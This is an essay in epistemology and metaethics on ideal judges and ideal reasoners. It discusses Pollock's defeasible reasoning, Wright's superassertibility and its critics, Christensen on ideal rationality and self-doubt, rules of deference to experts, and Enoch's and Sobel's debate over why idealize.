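An attendant mentions that a red lamp is pointing at the wall. This is an undercutting defeater, so you should suspend judgement about the wall's colour.

Then you look up and see that the lamp is off. The wall's appearance is again a good reason to think that it is red, so you regain your warrant for believing it.

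The philosopher John Pollock gave rules for cases like this. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock 1994) starts from a simple version, in which an argument stands if nothing attacks it or any earlier step it depends on. It falls if a standing argument attacks it, or if it depends on a step that has fallen. It stands again if all its attackers fall and the steps it depends on stand. In the gallery, nothing attacks your observation that the lamp is off, so that observation stands. It defeats the argument that red light is falling on the wall. That was the only argument against trusting the wall's appearance, so your original argument stands.

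The judgement that the wall is red may be superassertible even if you lose your warrant for it at first. Your first glance can't be the state s in Wright's definition, because you lost your warrant when you improved on that glance by listening to the attendant. Your state after you saw that the lamp was off might be s. If the ceiling lights turn out to be red too, that state also fails, but a later one may succeed, perhaps after you have carried a chip of the paint outside. The judgement can lose its warrant many times, as long as it eventually reaches a state after which it keeps its warrant, though you may well not know when you have reached that state.

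Pollock's simple rules don't settle every case. Suppose you are in a windowless room and one friend tells you it is raining, while another, equally reliable, tells you it is sunny. Each report gives you an argument against the other. Under the rules, you can't accept either argument until you have rejected the other, so you have no way to begin applying them. Pollock thought you should believe neither friend, and he amended his rules to give that result.

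### Thinking harder about the same evidence

Some improvements need no new evidence. A council official could think of the critic's objection herself while rereading the accident figures. She would learn nothing new about the junction, but she would lose her warrant for believing that the camera worked.

Pollock's own survey, also called *Defeasible Reasoning*, uses this kind of change to separate two standards. A conclusion is justified if it is undefeated given all the reasoning the thinker has done so far. It is warranted, in Pollock's stronger sense, if it would be undefeated after all possible reasoning from the same starting information. He calls this "justification in the limit", and we can call it ideal warrant.

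Wright allows both the evidence and the reasoning to improve, whereas Pollock holds the evidence fixed. Ideal warrant is therefore a poor standard of correctness for judgements about the weather. In the room without windows, you could think about your two friends for ever without having an ideal warrant for believing that it is raining or that it isn't, even though one friend is right. Ideal warrant is a more plausible standard in arithmetic, because anyone who can multiply can discover that 8,051 is 83 times 97 without leaving the room. Pollock describes ideally warranted conclusions as the target of reasoning, which is a more modest claim than that they are always true.

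### Changing your mind finitely often

It would be convenient to have a machine that printed all the ideally warranted conclusions and nothing else. A computer can do this for the theorems of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not"). It works through every possible proof and prints the theorem each one proves, so it eventually prints every theorem and never prints anything else. Logicians call a set "recursively enumerable" if a mechanical procedure can list its members in this way.

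Pollock explains why no machine can do the same for reasoning that allows defeat. Suppose the machine has a good but defeasible reason to believe p. If not-p is a theorem of logic, that would defeat p, so the machine must check that not-p isn't a theorem before it prints p. But a result that Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s implies that no mechanical procedure can list all the non-theorems. The machine might search for ever without either finding a proof of not-p or establishing that there isn't one. A machine that always waited for this check to finish would therefore leave out some warranted conclusions, while one that didn't wait would sometimes print conclusions that it should have rejected.

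Pollock's solution, which he developed in *How to reason defeasibly* (1992), was to let the machine change its mind. His program OSCAR draws conclusions from the reasoning it has done so far and withdraws them if it later finds a defeater. The right test for such a program is whether its verdicts eventually settle in the right place. Pollock called a set defeasibly enumerable if it meets the following condition. There is a mechanical procedure that produces a provisional list A₁, then A₂, then A₃ and so on, with a definite answer at each stage about what is on the list, such that for every p:

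*If p belongs to the set A, then there is a stage n such that p is on every list from Aₙ onwards.*

*If p does not belong to A, then there is a stage n such that p is missing from every list from Aₙ onwards.*

So the machine may put p on the list, remove it and restore it, but it can do this only finitely many times. There is no limit on how many times that might be, and the machine doesn't have to announce that it has finished. (Putnam had studied procedures of this kind in 1965, in a paper on what he called trial and error predicates.)

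Suppose, for example, that the machine has a defeasible reason to believe p, and that the only possible defeater is a proof of not-p. The machine puts p on the list at once and starts searching for such a proof. If there is one, the machine eventually finds it and removes p for good; otherwise p stays on the list forever. So the machine changes its verdict at most once. But if p is still on the list after a million steps, that alone doesn't show that it will stay there.

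Some chains of argument never settle. Suppose that a second argument defeats the first, a third defeats the second, and so on without end. A reasoner who discovers them one at a time will accept the first argument after one step, reject it after two, accept it again after three, and so on forever. Pollock's later theory gives a sensible result here. On that theory, a conclusion has ideal warrant only if its argument is undefeated on every consistent way of sorting the arguments into defeated and undefeated. There are two ways to sort this chain, one in which the odd-numbered arguments are undefeated and one in which the even-numbered ones are. The first argument is undefeated in only one of them, so its conclusion has no ideal warrant. The conclusion isn't superassertible on this evidence either, since there is no stage after which the reasoner will always accept it.

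### Twenty heads in a row

Philip Pettit doubted that ordinary claims based on evidence are ever superassertible. His example was the claim that a coin is fair, meaning that its probability of landing heads is close to a half. However many tosses you have recorded, a freak run of heads could still follow and destroy your warrant. He argued that if this is always possible, no warrant for the coin's fairness meets Wright's condition. He thought the same was true of every claim we support by generalising from observations.

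The chance that a fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. But a machine that tossed the coin once a second would take only about 24 days, on average, to produce such a run. If the machine never stopped, the run would be practically certain to come up.

Wright replied that Pettit had confused the possibility of defeat with actual defeat. The claim that the coin is fair is superassertible if some series of tosses supports it and every larger series would in fact continue to support it. If a freak run after your first hundred tosses defeats your warrant, that shows only that a hundred tosses were too few.

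Whether this reply works depends on what you claim about the coin and how you test it. If you have seen ten heads in 20 tosses and the next 20 are all heads, the proportion of heads rises from 50% to 75%. After a million evenly split tosses, the same run raises it only to 50.001%. Suppose you claim that the probability of heads is between 49% and 51%, and you test this by the proportion of heads in all the tosses so far. For a fair coin, the strong law of large numbers implies that this proportion will, with probability 1, eventually enter that range and stay there, so Wright's reply seems to succeed in this case.

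Under a common statistical test, more evidence may never settle a verdict. Suppose you believe that a coin is exactly fair unless the results so far are so lopsided that a fair coin would produce results that lopsided less than 5% of the time. If you repeat this test after every toss, a fair coin will with probability 1 fail it infinitely often, so your verdict will never settle. You can repair the test by demanding stronger evidence against fairness as the number of tosses grows, but then superassertibility depends on a careful choice of test as well as on having more information.

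Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, makes the related objection that many of our tests are not "sure fire" even in ideal conditions. Someone who counts the books on a shelf and gets the wrong number must have made a mistake, such as missing a thin one. But someone who tosses a fair coin 20 times, gets 20 heads and concludes that it is biased may have done everything properly. Better eyesight or more patience would not have prevented the error.

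Edwards revises superassertibility to allow for this, but argues that if truth for statements about probability means superassertibility in this revised sense, then an anti-realist theory of what such statements mean can't be compositional in Michael Dummett's sense. Roughly, a compositional theory explains complicated statements in terms of simpler ones that people can understand first. A problem of this kind could arise because whether 20 heads discredit the claim that a coin is fair depends on how probable they would be if it were fair. It seems, then, that nobody could understand one statement about probability without already understanding others.

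One could also weaken Wright's condition and require only that the verdict eventually become stable, as Pollock does for OSCAR, rather than that it reach a state after which *no* improvement would defeat it. Suppose there is an endless pile of cards, each recording one toss of a fair coin. Someone who reads them in the order of the tosses will almost certainly settle on the correct verdict that the coin is fair. But however many cards she has read, enough heads remain in the pile that a very unlucky reader could draw only heads for years. If every possible draw counts as an improvement, the judgement that the coin is fair never becomes safe from defeat, even though the orderly reader's verdict becomes stable.

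Wright can avoid this result by counting only the draws that people would actually make. If we accept eventual stability instead, the verdict may depend on the order in which someone reads the cards, because an endless mixture of heads and tails can be rearranged to give almost any long-run proportion.

Wright thinks his view suits probability especially well. He asks what it could mean to say that the coin had a definite probability if every series of tosses that supported a claim about that probability belonged to a larger series that didn't. A realist might answer that the probability would consist in the coin's weight and shape. The realist could also ask about a coin melted down after two tosses. Wright would have to consider the results that further tosses would have produced, and if tosses are a matter of chance, there may be no fact about what those results would have been.

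Pettit made a similar objection about jokes. He took a joke to be funny if it would amuse normal people, those who don't laugh at everything and aren't too gloomy to laugh at anything. The guests who laughed at the dinner joke seemed normal, but we might always discover later that they were drunk. Wright answers as before that we can't guarantee the guests were sober, but the joke's funniness is undermined only if they weren't, or if something else was wrong with their reaction.

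### Are the true statements the undefeated ones?

Even if many statements are superassertible, the superassertible statements may not be the same as the true ones. Not-p is true if and only if p is not true, but the same rule doesn't hold for warrant. If you have no evidence either way about whether a lake contains an even number of fish, you have no warrant for believing that it does, but that doesn't give you a warrant for believing that it doesn't.

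James Van Cleve argued that superassertibility must break the rule too, because a superassertible statement needs a warrant. Wright replied that Van Cleve had forgotten that warrants belong to particular states of information. You may have no warrant for either answer now and still be able to get one by draining the lake. Wright needs only that if no attainable state would warrant p, then some attainable state would warrant not-p. He accepts this and defends it by comparison with intuitionistic mathematics, in which a proof that p can't be proved counts as a proof of not-p. On this view, good grounds for thinking that no evidence could ever support p are also grounds for denying p.

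Wright's rule works badly for trivial facts about the past. Hoffmann mentions the statement that Winston Churchill sneezed seven times on 14 August 1938. If we have good grounds for thinking that all the evidence is gone, the rule requires us to deny that he sneezed seven times. But it also requires us to deny every other number, including zero, although one of them must be right. An anti-realist can avoid this by refusing to accept that the evidence is gone for good, but that relies again on Peirce's hope. Wright himself says that the past is one of the hardest subjects for views of this kind.

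Hoffmann thinks the trouble is more general. He argues, in roughly five steps, that Wright's theory fails the same kind of test that Wright uses against a cruder theory, on which being true is just having a warrant here and now.

1. Truth can't be the same as some other property if a statement could have one without the other.
2. This is why truth isn't warrant here and now. People in 1050 may have had a warrant for believing that the earth was flat.
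3. We know that truth and warrant can come apart because we can conceive of cases in which they do. We can't find out by observation, because we have no separate list of truths to compare with our warranted beliefs.
4. We can also conceive of true statements that no attainable information would ever warrant.
5. If we can conceive of something, that is some evidence that it is possible. So we have evidence that truth isn't superassertibility either.

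Hoffmann gives three examples for the fourth step. The first, from Putnam, is an extraterrestrial who lived at a place and time we can never reach. The second is the exact amount and type of matter inside a black hole, from which no information escapes. The third is the exact position and momentum of a quantum particle, which nobody can measure at the same time.

The third step misdescribes Wright's case against the cruder theory. His 1996 paper relies on the rule about negation and on the fact that the evidence sometimes favours neither side, as it did for you at the lake. This argument doesn't depend on what anyone can conceive, and his reply to Van Cleve explains why it doesn't carry over to superassertibility. So Wright isn't using an argument against others that he rejects when it is applied to his own view. But the fourth and fifth steps could still be right without the third.

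Wright has an answer to some examples of this kind. Suppose that Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true although nobody could ever prove it. Wright objects that describing the case this way already assumes that a claim can be true even if no evidence could establish it, which is the point in dispute. Tim Kenyon has similarly suggested that we find such cases conceivable only because we start with a dubious idea of truth.

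Van Cleve replied that the same defence is open to someone who claims that a statement is true if and only if a certain oracle announces it. If we object that the oracle could be wrong, he can answer that we have assumed that truth is something other than what the oracle announces. Hoffmann concludes that without evidence from what we can conceive, we couldn't refute even this theory. Wright thinks we could, because the theory can't make sense of how people who have never heard of the oracle make and correct statements. Wright seems right about the oracle, but his argument doesn't show that superassertibility behaves as truth should. In *Superassertibility and the equivalence schema*, Deborah Smith argues that Wright's attempt to prove that it is superassertible that p if and only if p depends on a premise he hasn't properly supported.

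Hoffmann's examples vary in strength. The particle is a counterexample only if it has an exact position and momentum at the same time, and Hoffmann acknowledges that the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics denies this. Wright can say that only our location keeps us from knowing about the extraterrestrial, and that an investigator who had lived nearby would have known. Hoffmann answers that if Wright removes every limit of this sort, he is no longer talking about information that people like us could have. A realist could agree that someone who could visit every place and time, and ignore the laws of physics, would miss nothing.

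This seems to be the most serious problem for Wright. If the attainable states are close to those humans could reach, there are obvious truths that no attainable state warrants. The further he extends them beyond that, the less his view differs from realism.

All three examples are truths that aren't superassertible. Terence Horgan proposed an opposite example, in which a brain in a vat has superassertible but false beliefs. Hoffmann doesn't rely on it because it isn't clear that such a brain could have beliefs about the outside world. So the three examples don't rule out that every undefeated judgement is correct, although Simon Blackburn and Andy Egan have debated whether a moral error could survive every improvement.

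Hoffmann's target is also the claim that truth is superassertibility in every subject, but Wright says in his 1996 paper that *Truth and Objectivity* does not defend it. Wright thinks that truth may consist in different things in different subjects, much as two different minerals both count as jade. In physics it may consist in matching facts that nobody could discover. He can make no sense of a joke whose funniness humans could never recognise, so superassertibility can suit comedy even if it doesn't suit astronomy. J. J. Barton conceded more in a 2007 doctoral thesis, arguing that many objections to Wright's system disappear if we treat it as a theory of warrant instead of truth.

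Wright suggests that ethics, and perhaps philosophy, could be like comedy in this respect. He imagines someone who thinks a true claim in ethics is just one that survives the most careful and well-informed argument, and asks what this person would do worse than anyone else in a moral discussion. Horgan thinks she has confused truth with superassertibility, which, unlike truth, is about evidence. But if the confusion would never lead her to argue badly or accept a worse conclusion, it is hard to say what her mistake is.

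The same could be true of the objection to the speed camera. It could become impossible to find out whether the camera prevented any accidents, since that depends on what cars and drivers did, but whether the objection removes the support that the council offered is a question about reasons. Suppose a councillor admits that the objection would survive every reply and every further discovery, but still insists that it leaves that support intact. Unlike someone who wonders what is inside a black hole, he can't point to anything that the critics might have missed.

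## The view that ideal reasoners set the standard for rational belief, not for truth

Pollock's ideal warrant depends only on the evidence a thinker already has. Many epistemologists also hold the evidence fixed and ask what a perfect reasoner would believe from it. They don't expect the answer always to be true, because they use the ideal reasoner to study what it is rational to believe.

### A perfect reasoner with imperfect information

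Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact, but the epistemologist's ideal reasoner may know very few facts. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, describes her as someone who thinks perfectly about limited information. She never believes something because she wants it to be true, and she respects both her evidence and the logical relations among the claims she has beliefs about.

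Her beliefs come in degrees, or credences, which run from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). These credences are probabilistically coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability:

*P(A) is never less than 0.*

*If A is a truth of logic, P(A) = 1.*

*If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).*

The second law requires her to be certain of every truth of logic, however complicated, which makes her logically omniscient. If we count arithmetic as part of logic, she is certain, without doing any division, that 8,051 isn't prime.

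Coherence alone isn't enough for rationality, since someone could coherently be 99% confident that the moon is made of cheese. The ideal reasoner also has to respond properly to evidence. On the usual account, when she learns E, her new credence in H equals her old credence in H given E, which is P(H and E) divided by P(E).

Suppose a painting disappears from a small museum, and only Anna and Ben had keys. The ideal reasoner starts with a credence of 0.5 in each being the thief. Then the police find one of Ben's hairs beside the empty frame. She thinks they had a 90% chance of finding it if Ben was the thief, and a 10% chance if Anna was. Her credence that Ben did it becomes:

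*(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9*

In fact Anna stole the painting and left the hair there. The ideal reasoner is 90% confident of something false, although she has made no mistake. A guard who accused Anna because he disliked her would be right but irrational. If a neighbour produces a film of Anna carrying the painting to her car, the ideal credence in Ben's guilt falls to almost nothing, but the thief hasn't changed.

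So the ideal reasoner's verdict shows what a body of evidence supports. This makes her a promising judge of the critic's objection to the speed camera, because she can say how strongly the council's figures support the claim that the camera prevented accidents without knowing whether it did.

But it isn't clear that her verdict *makes* a belief rational. Christensen denies that questions about rationality reduce to questions about what ideal reasoners would believe. For example, any ideal reasoner might be confident that there are conscious beings who can't remember making an error in reasoning, because she is one. It doesn't follow that everyone else should be confident of this. Like the light that makes the chameleon turn green, the judge has changed the thing we wanted her to judge. Christensen therefore uses her to study standards of rationality that don't get their authority from her.

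### Why use a standard nobody can meet?

No human is certain of every logical truth. Critics of idealised epistemology ask why rules for imaginary thinkers should apply to people, whose limited time and memory are central to their situation.

Christensen replies that people often judge rationality by standards that a thinker can't meet. When we call a paranoid schizophrenic irrational, we don't imply that he could do better. Probably nobody is entirely free of wishful thinking, but we understand what complete freedom from it would be, and we can say that one person is closer to it than another. Christensen compares this to cars, which can't be perfectly efficient but are better, other things being equal, the closer they come to it. He adds that if we defined perfect reasoning by what humans can do, we would be assuming that no possible thinker could reason better than humans can.

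In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel develops the idea of a scale by measuring how far people's credences are from coherence. She argues that suitable steps towards coherence bring more of its benefits. Jennifer Rose Carr also defends the study of ideals in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, where she contrasts it with the study of norms that most humans can satisfy most of the time. She defends it by asking what people mean when they evaluate beliefs and what purpose those evaluations serve.

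The case against the ideal is stronger if we use it as a guide to how to think. Suppose someone wants to check whether her complicated beliefs about 100 simple claims could all be true together. The simple claims can be true or false in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations, and a machine that checked a billion of these a second would need roughly 40 trillion years to check them all. There are often shortcuts, but nobody knows of one that is always fast. So a person can't wait until all her beliefs are coherent before she acts.

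The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that an ideally rational agent learns nothing by reasoning, since she already knows whatever follows from what she knows. Someone looking for a factor of 8,051 by hand has to decide whether to stop after trying 79 or keep going. The ideal reasoner never faces this decision, so we can't learn from her beliefs about the number how long it was sensible to search.

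Christensen doubts that philosophers are especially good at writing manuals for better thinking, and he sees no reason why this should be epistemology's only purpose. That seems fair, but it concedes that an ideal may measure how far we fall short without telling us how to improve, just as a marathon record can measure how slow I am without telling me how to train. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a reply to Carr, goes further. It argues that results about idealised thinkers support robust norms only if we confirm that those results also hold in other settings, and that we need non-ideal frameworks to understand what norms for belief fundamentally are.

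### Jocko's coffee

Limited thinkers can't reach the ideal. Christensen found that it also sometimes seems irrational even to try.

Suppose you prove a fairly complicated theorem of logic, T, and check the proof several times. You are very confident of T, but you wouldn't bet your house against a nickel that the proof is correct, because you have made mistakes before when checking your bank balance. Let M be the claim that you have come to believe T falsely, through a mistake in reasoning. M entails that T is false, so your credence in not-T should be at least as high as your credence in M. If you give M a credence of 0.01, your credence in T can be at most 0.99. But T is a truth of logic, so coherence requires you to give it a credence of 1.

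The same problem affects ordinary claims. Someone who isn't sure that 83 divides 8,051 will be more confident that a warehouse holds 8,051 apples than that it holds 8,051 apples that would fit exactly into 83 equal rows. Because 83 does divide 8,051, the two claims are equivalent, so a coherent reasoner would give them the same credence.

You might reply that your proof of T also proves that M is false, so you have the best possible reason to be certain that you haven't made this mistake. Christensen tests this reply with a story. You worked on the proof after having coffee with your friend Jocko, and your palms are sweaty with excitement. A trusted colleague now tells you that Jocko has been putting a drug in people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of people prone to reasoning errors, and the other 1% are immune. Those affected notice nothing wrong with their thinking, but most notice that their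 palms are unusually sweaty.

It would be absurd to answer that you have nothing to worry about because you have just proved T. But if that answer was good before you heard about the drug, it should still be good now, because the proof hasn't changed.

Suppose you are immune and your proof is flawless. Some philosophers, including Ralph Wedgwood, have suggested that evidence of a mistake needn't affect your justification if you haven't made one. Christensen agrees that you are in a better position than the others, who have already reasoned badly, but he thinks it would still be irrational for you to ignore the colleague's warning. You have no way to tell that you are immune except by relying on the reasoning that the warning calls into question.

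We can also ask what a reasoner who never makes a mistake should believe about herself. Jordan Howard Sobel held that an ideal mind would be certain of its own coherence. He pointed out that a coherent reasoner who doubted her own coherence would accept bets that she was sure to lose. For instance, if she is 99% confident that she is coherent, she should think it fair to lose $1 if she is and win $99 if she isn't. Since she is coherent, she loses the dollar.

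Christensen replies that the bookmaker profits only because he knows a fact that the bettor doesn't. In the usual argument for coherence, an incoherent person accepts bets that lose money however the world turns out, whereas this bet would pay if the bettor were incoherent. Losing it is no more a sign of irrationality than losing a fair bet to someone who has already seen the result.

A perfect record wouldn't justify certainty either, because a reasoner can be flawless until noon and make her first mistake at one minute past. Nor would a feeling of perfect clarity, since a drug might produce that too. And she can't establish her reliability by proving 10,000 theorems and observing that she was right every time, if her only evidence that she was right is those same proofs. Christensen compares this to testing a fuel gauge by reading it, concluding that the tank is half full, and noting that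 the gauge agrees. (Having someone else check the proofs would help, though it raises the further matter of who checks the checker.)

### Which ideals conflict?

Christensen identifies three ideals that the flawless reasoner can't satisfy together:

- Logic: her credences should be coherent, so she should be certain of T.
- Evidence: her beliefs about ordinary matters of fact, including her own reliability, should fit her evidence. After the warning she should therefore suspect that the drug has affected her.
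- Integration: her confidence in a conclusion should reflect what she believes about the reliability of the thinking that led to it.

If she is certain of T and suspects that the drug has affected her, she violates integration. She can restore it by dismissing the colleague's warning, but then she ignores good evidence. If she becomes less confident of T, she takes account of the warning but is no longer coherent. Christensen calls this Murphy's law for epistemology, because the mere possibility that her thinking about T has gone wrong guarantees that she falls short of some ideal.

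The usual method of updating credences doesn't help. If she is coherent and her credence in T is 1, then her credence in T conditional on any evidence is also 1, so after updating on the evidence that Jocko drugged her, she is still certain of T.

If we gave the ideal reasoner complete knowledge, she would know she was immune, but her credences would then match the facts and no longer show what anyone should believe on incomplete evidence. In the museum case, for example, she would know that Anna was the thief. We could instead imagine a reasoner who never thinks about her own reliability. Christensen compares her to someone who is absolutely certain that it is four o'clock because it has never occurred to her that her watch might be wrong.

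Another proposal is to let her doubt whether the *sentence* expressing T is true, given that she seems to have a proof and may have been drugged. Christensen's example of Cherry and Kelly raises a problem for this proposal. Cherry reasons flawlessly to a conclusion that Kelly reaches through a series of blunders, and they have equally good reasons to trust themselves. If all that matters is that each seems to have a good argument, their beliefs are equally rational, but Cherry's seems more rational than Kelly's.

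Christensen thinks we should keep all three ideals and accept that they conflict. Scientists likewise want theories to be simple and to fit the data, and they don't abandon either aim because a simpler theory sometimes fits less well. This seems reasonable, but if two flawless reasoners could balance the ideals differently, we can't settle how confident to be of T by asking what *the* ideal reasoner would believe. We need a further account of how to balance the ideals, which Christensen suspects will be hard to state formally.

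The conflict between what you see and what you know about yourself also arises outside logic. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, you identify someone you saw close up, then learn that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially under stress. It seems you should become less sure, but it isn't obvious by how much, or what justifies discounting evidence as strong as having been there.

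### Deferring to an ideal reasoner

You can still try to be guided by an ideal reasoner even if you don't know exactly what she would think. Suppose you have read the police file on the painting but can't follow the statistics. You think an ideal reasoner with the same file would have a credence of either 0.9 or 0.3 that Ben did it, and you consider the two equally likely.

The simplest rule of deference, which philosophers call Reflection, requires you to adopt her opinions on the assumption that they are the ideal ones. If Q is a complete set of credences, the rule is:

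*P(H, given that Q is ideal) = Q(H)*

Your credence should therefore be an average of the two possibilities:

*(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.6*

You now know that the ideal credence is either 0.9 or 0.3, so it isn't 0.6. But you don't know which, and choosing one at random would hardly be an improvement.

Reflection fails if the ideal reasoner can be unsure that her own opinions are ideal. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such a reasoner modest. Suppose that the reasoner whose credence is 0.9 is only 90% sure that her opinions are the ideal ones, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the ideal opinions are those of the reasoner at 0.3, who has no such doubts. Assuming that the first reasoner's opinions are ideal, you should be certain that they are, but Reflection tells you to share her credence in that claim, which is only 90%.

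Adam Elga and others repaired the rule by having you adopt the opinions she would have if she learned that hers were the ideal ones:

*P(H, given that Q is ideal) = Q(H, given that Q is ideal)*

Her credence of 0.9 already takes account of the chance that 0.3 is ideal. If she too follows the repaired rule, it is an average of her credence on the assumption that her own opinions are ideal, which we can call x, and the other reasoner's credence of 0.3:

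*0.9 = (0.9 × x) + (0.1 × 0.3)*

So x is about 0.97. You should average 0.97 and 0.3, which gives about 0.63 instead of 0.6.

A reasoner can be modest without having been drugged. Christensen and Elga each adapted an example from Timothy Williamson about a clock with no markings. If you glance at the clock from across a room, how confident you should be that the hand points to 17 minutes past may depend on exactly where it points. You can't quite see that, so you may be unsure how confident you should be. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* objects that both philosophers misdescribe ideal agents, who can make random errors but not systematic ones.

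Dorst and colleagues think the repaired rule is correct but too weak. In a version of their example, a box contains a red or a green ball, and you have a credence of 0.5 in each. If the ball is red, the supposed expert is 80% confident that it is green. If it is green, she is 80% confident that it is red. You both know this. If she learned that she was 80% confident that the ball was green, she could work out that it was red, and so could you. You therefore agree with her in the way the repaired rule requires, although she always favours the wrong colour. If you let her choose an even-money bet for you, you would be certain to lose.

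They propose that deferring to someone means being willing to give her power of attorney. Whatever decision you face, you should expect to do at least as well by letting her credences decide as by using your own. You wouldn't give power of attorney to the expert who always favours the wrong colour. But suppose she is 90% confident that the ball is red when it is red, and 80% confident that it is green when it is green. She always favours the right colour and is more confident in it than you are, so you should be happy to let her choose.

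This kind of deference doesn't require your credence to equal the average of her possible credences. Her possible credences in red average (0.9 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.55, while yours is 0.5. You can prefer her judgement to yours in every decision and still have a credence of 0.5, because you don't yet know what her judgement is.

Dorst and colleagues prove that their proposal is equivalent to a rule about estimates, which they call Total Trust. For any quantity and any threshold t, if you learned only that the expert's estimate was at least t, your own estimate should be at least t as well. They also prove that you satisfy this rule if and only if you expect the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every measure of accuracy in the fairly broad class they consider reasonable.

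But an ideal reasoner might not trust even her own best response. In *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty*, Christensen argues that there are good reasons to doubt principles that forbid holding beliefs you suspect are irrational, including Elga's repaired rule. If he is right, an ideal reasoner might reasonably be unsure how much someone should defer to the ideal.

### Is closer always better?

Suppose Sam's credence that it will rain is 0.7, and his credence that it will stay dry is 0.5. These add up to 1.2 rather than 1, so he is incoherent. He would pay 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't, and so lose 20 cents whether or not it rains.

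If Sam lowers both credences by 0.1, to 0.6 and 0.4, he becomes coherent, and he becomes more accurate whether or not it rains. This is the sort of improvement Staffel has in mind. One common measure of inaccuracy squares the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and adds up the results. On this measure, Sam's inaccuracy falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if it rains, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it stays dry.

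Sam could also have become coherent by lowering only his credence in rain, to 0.5. If it then rained, his inaccuracy would be 0.50, higher than the 0.34 he started with. So how he becomes coherent matters, as well as whether he does.

Correcting one fault can also do harm if that fault was offsetting another. A woman buying a house has read a survey that, as a whole, supports a credence of 0.6 that the roof needs replacing. She has forgotten the page about damp in the loft, and the rest supports only 0.4, but she is a pessimist and adds 0.2, which brings her to 0.6. If a friend cures her pessimism, her credence drops to 0.4. She now responds perfectly to everything she remembers, but she is likely to offer too much for the house.

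Christensen allows for such cases by claiming only that greater coherence is better *other things being equal*. This protects the claim, but a limited thinker needs to know when other things are equal, and she may not be able to tell which of her faults cancel each other out.

Imitating the ideal reasoner's confidence is risky even when you follow good rules. She can go through a hundred valid steps from a premise and be at least as confident of the conclusion as she was of the premise. If you have a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, your chance of getting through all hundred without a mistake is about 37%. Worsnip, in *Isolating Correct Reasoning*, argues that your justification can weaken over a long chain of deductions even if every step is valid, partly because you have reason to suspect a mistake. He thinks the actual risk of error also matters,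 since someone who draws a valid inference by luck isn't as justified in believing the conclusion as the premise.

The squash player solved his problem by asking an ideal version of himself for advice instead of copying that ideal self. That doesn't work so well for the person who drank Jocko's coffee. An ideal adviser who could see that the proof was valid would want her to be certain of T. She would then be certain of something true, but she would have had no good reason to dismiss the warning. We could tell the adviser to ignore her own knowledge of logic, but then we would have to decide how much.

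## The view that facts come first and ideal judges only track them

A realist can agree that we should listen to an ideal judge, but he thinks this is because she is good at detecting facts that don't depend on her. He can add that people who reject this explanation have trouble saying why the judge should be ideal.

### Why charge the battery?

David Enoch made this point in *Why Idealize?* (2005). You could make your watch more reliable by charging the battery or cleaning the mechanism, and this makes sense because the time doesn't depend on your watch. If the time were whatever your watch showed, the watch would be right even with a dying battery, and accuracy would give you no reason to charge it.

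Enoch thinks the same applies to ideal judges. We ask what Ruth would think about her neighbour's gnomes if she were calm and well informed, because anger and ignorance lead people to wrong answers. A philosopher who holds that the ideal Ruth's verdict *makes* a judgement correct can't give this reason, because on his view there is no right answer apart from her verdict. He needs another reason to prefer the calm Ruth to the angry one.

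A defender of idealisation might say that the ideal judge's verdicts fit our convictions better. Enoch replies that many theories could be constructed to fit the same convictions, so a theory needs something else in its favour. David Lewis suggested that idealising theories describe how people already justify their opinions, since we trust our desires more when we have fully imagined what we are choosing. Enoch answers that people trust these desires more because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that imagination helps them detect independent values.

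Enoch makes an exception for philosophers who admit that they are revising our ordinary ideas about value. This is a large concession because, as Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, many prominent idealisers, including Lewis, Brandt and Railton, offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

The argument also seems to overlook that people can have good reasons to improve a procedure that tracks nothing. For example, when a club's committee votes on new members, it makes people members rather than finding out who is already a member. A sensible club still insists on a quorum and a secret ballot, because they make the vote fairer and harder to rig. Enoch's opponents need to find a reason of that kind.

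### Ice cream and accurate forecasts

Sobel describes a careful test of which ice cream you like best. The testers clean your palate between flavours, make sure you are equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can run the test without anyone knowing which answer to hope for. These precautions help you form an accurate impression of what it would be like for you to eat each flavour, which is a fact about experience, not about value. Once you have that impression, your liking one flavour best can *make* it your favourite.

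Sobel gives the same explanation for consulting informed desires about how to live. A woman may want to marry her high school sweetheart without realising that they are incompatible. In a sense, she wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. If what is good for her depends on what she wants, it makes sense to count the desires she would have if she knew what she was choosing.

Enoch also argued that subjectivists should start with actual desires, because their theories are supposed to connect a person's good with the person as she is. Sobel answers that somebody who would love butter pecan ice cream is already connected to it, even if she has never tried it and doesn't want any. Travellers who ask local people where to eat don't worry that the desires they form as a result will be alien to them.

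This gives a subjectivist a reason to inform the judge without assuming any independent facts about value. (Enoch rejects this in his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.) But that reason doesn't justify the other improvements philosophers make to the judge. Ruth might foresee exactly how her neighbour's face would fall, and her anger might make her want to tell him all the more. Her forecast is already accurate, so the need for accuracy gives us no reason to calm her down. Sobel defends only theories of well-being, and Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, sees no prospect of extending the reply to moral or aesthetic value.

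Even when the question is only what is good for someone, giving them an accurate forecast may change them. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith imagines a bliss-inducing machine whose users regularly come to see time in it as the highest good. You currently care more about other things, but you learn that you would agree with them if you tried it. Perhaps you would discover something you had missed, or perhaps you would become an addict. If your ideal desires determine what is good for you, we can't check them against an independent fact about what is good for you, as we could check a watch against the actual time. Someone who holds this view therefore needs another way to tell insight from addiction.

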